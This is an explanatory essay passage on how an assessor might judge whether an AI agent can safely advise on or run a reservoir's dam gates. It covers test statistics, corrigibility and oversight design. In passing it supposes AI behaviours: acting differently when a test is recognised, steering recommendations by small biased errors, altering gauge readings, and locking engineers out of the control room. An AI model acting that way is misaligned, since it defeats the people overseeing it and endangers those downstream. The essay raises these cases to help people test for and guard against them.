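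A better-human agent reasons somewhat as people do, but without failings such as selfishness and weakness of will. Arvan worries that removing one failing can make another worse. Partiality towards oneself and one's friends is often a fault, but an agent with none might sacrifice millions of people for a moral ideal. People also disagree about what a better human would be, so some might consider an agent saintly while others consider it fanatical.

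A human-like agent shares our moral psychology, including the temptation to abuse power. Following Hume and Rawls, Arvan holds that justice is realistic only among people roughly equal in strength, so that nobody can dominate the rest. An agent much cleverer than people would upset that balance. But if its owners kept it under strict control, they might be mistreating a person, because a being with feelings and interests like ours would plausibly have similar rights.

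Arvan relies heavily on films and thought experiments and writes about agents at least as intelligent as people, so his argument shows little about today's reservoir agent. But his point about power also has real-world support, since people with power over others have often abused it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* adds that even a sufficiently human-like system would need good social motives, and that nobody yet knows how to produce them.

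Carlsmith uses "human-like" in a narrower sense, to describe motives built from human concepts. He points out that an agent that wants only paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense if its concept of a paperclip were the same as ours. So an agent with human-like motives in this sense can still be dangerous.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the agent makes 3,000 decisions in tests without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

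(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05

The solution is about 0.001, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1%. The agent may be far more reliable than that, but the tests can't show it. At a rate of 0.1%, a million decisions would include about 1,000 failures. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

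Tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose the assessor wrote 30 situations and reworded each 100 times. If the agent always does the same thing in every version of a situation, she has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

The bound also holds only if real decisions resemble the tests. Suppose the agent fails whenever a log jams a gate, which happens in one decision in 10,000. If the assessor draws her 3,000 cases at random from the company's records, there is a 74% chance that none involves a jam. The agent's failure rate is still only 0.01%, well within her bound. But a stormy winter could make jams a hundred times more common and raise the same agent's failure rate to 1%.

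The agent may also change after testing, or behave differently when it recognises a test. Minai warns that factory tests guarantee little about an agent that keeps learning. Arvan compares the problem to raising a child who behaves well at home and then leaves for college.

A clean record can be good evidence that an agent is reliable enough for work where mistakes are small and correctable, but it cannot show that an agent is safe to run a dam if one failure in a million decisions would destroy the town below.

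### An adviser, an operator and an agent beyond correction

According to Carlsmith, whether an agent is corrigible depends on what it can do and where it works. So the company might reasonably accept an agent as an adviser but not let it control the gates.

If the agent only recommends how much water to release, the assessor should ask whether the engineer on duty could spot a bad recommendation. She needs her own gauge readings and enough time to check the recommendation against them. On some days she should also work out a figure before she sees the agent's. If she approves every recommendation without reading it, the agent is deciding how much water to release, even if the company describes it as an adviser.

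The assessor should also look for steady errors in one direction. If an adviser recommends releasing an extra 0.2% of the remaining water each day, the extra releases will drain about 30% of the water in six months, though no single recommendation will look wrong. She should ask the adviser which options it rejected, since its values may affect what it leaves out.

If the agent can move the gates itself, she needs to know the most harm it could do before someone stops it. If a mechanical limit keeps each gate's movement to 10 cm an hour and an engineer checks every six hours, the agent can open a gate by at most 60 cm between checks. This limit holds whatever the agent's values are, provided that it can't get round it. She should therefore find out whether the agent can alter the gauge readings, spend money or give orders to other agents.

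She can then test how it treats forbidden actions by giving it a task it could finish faster by breaking a limit, and by telling it to stop halfway through. In his talk, Joe Carlsmith suggested the conscientious objector as a model. Such an agent may refuse an order it finds abhorrent, but does nothing to prevent people from retraining it or shutting it down. For example, the reservoir agent could refuse to release water onto a campsite, but it would not lock the engineer out of the control room. If the company later upgrades the agent or gives it new powers, it should make one change at a time, and she should repeat these tests.

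The strict view becomes much more relevant if nobody could overrule the agent or switch it off in time, because the agent's long-term aims then matter a great deal and its first serious mistake may be permanent. If that mistake could destroy a town, no feasible number of tests would be enough. The assessor should ask why the agent has to be beyond correction, since often nobody will have decided that it should be. The engineers who could work the gates by hand may have retired, or the agent may act faster than anyone can follow. Training new engineers or slowing the agent down will usually be easier than proving that its values are good enough. If the company can do neither, it should give the agent control only of things it could accept losing, such as an ornamental pond.

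An agent that accepts correction can also be changed for the worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* answers a critic who complained that alignment researchers would worry whether or not an AI resisted attempts to turn it evil, since one that doesn't resist is easily turned evil. The assessor therefore also has to ask who can change the agent's instructions. The company could require two engineers to approve any change but let either one switch the agent off alone.
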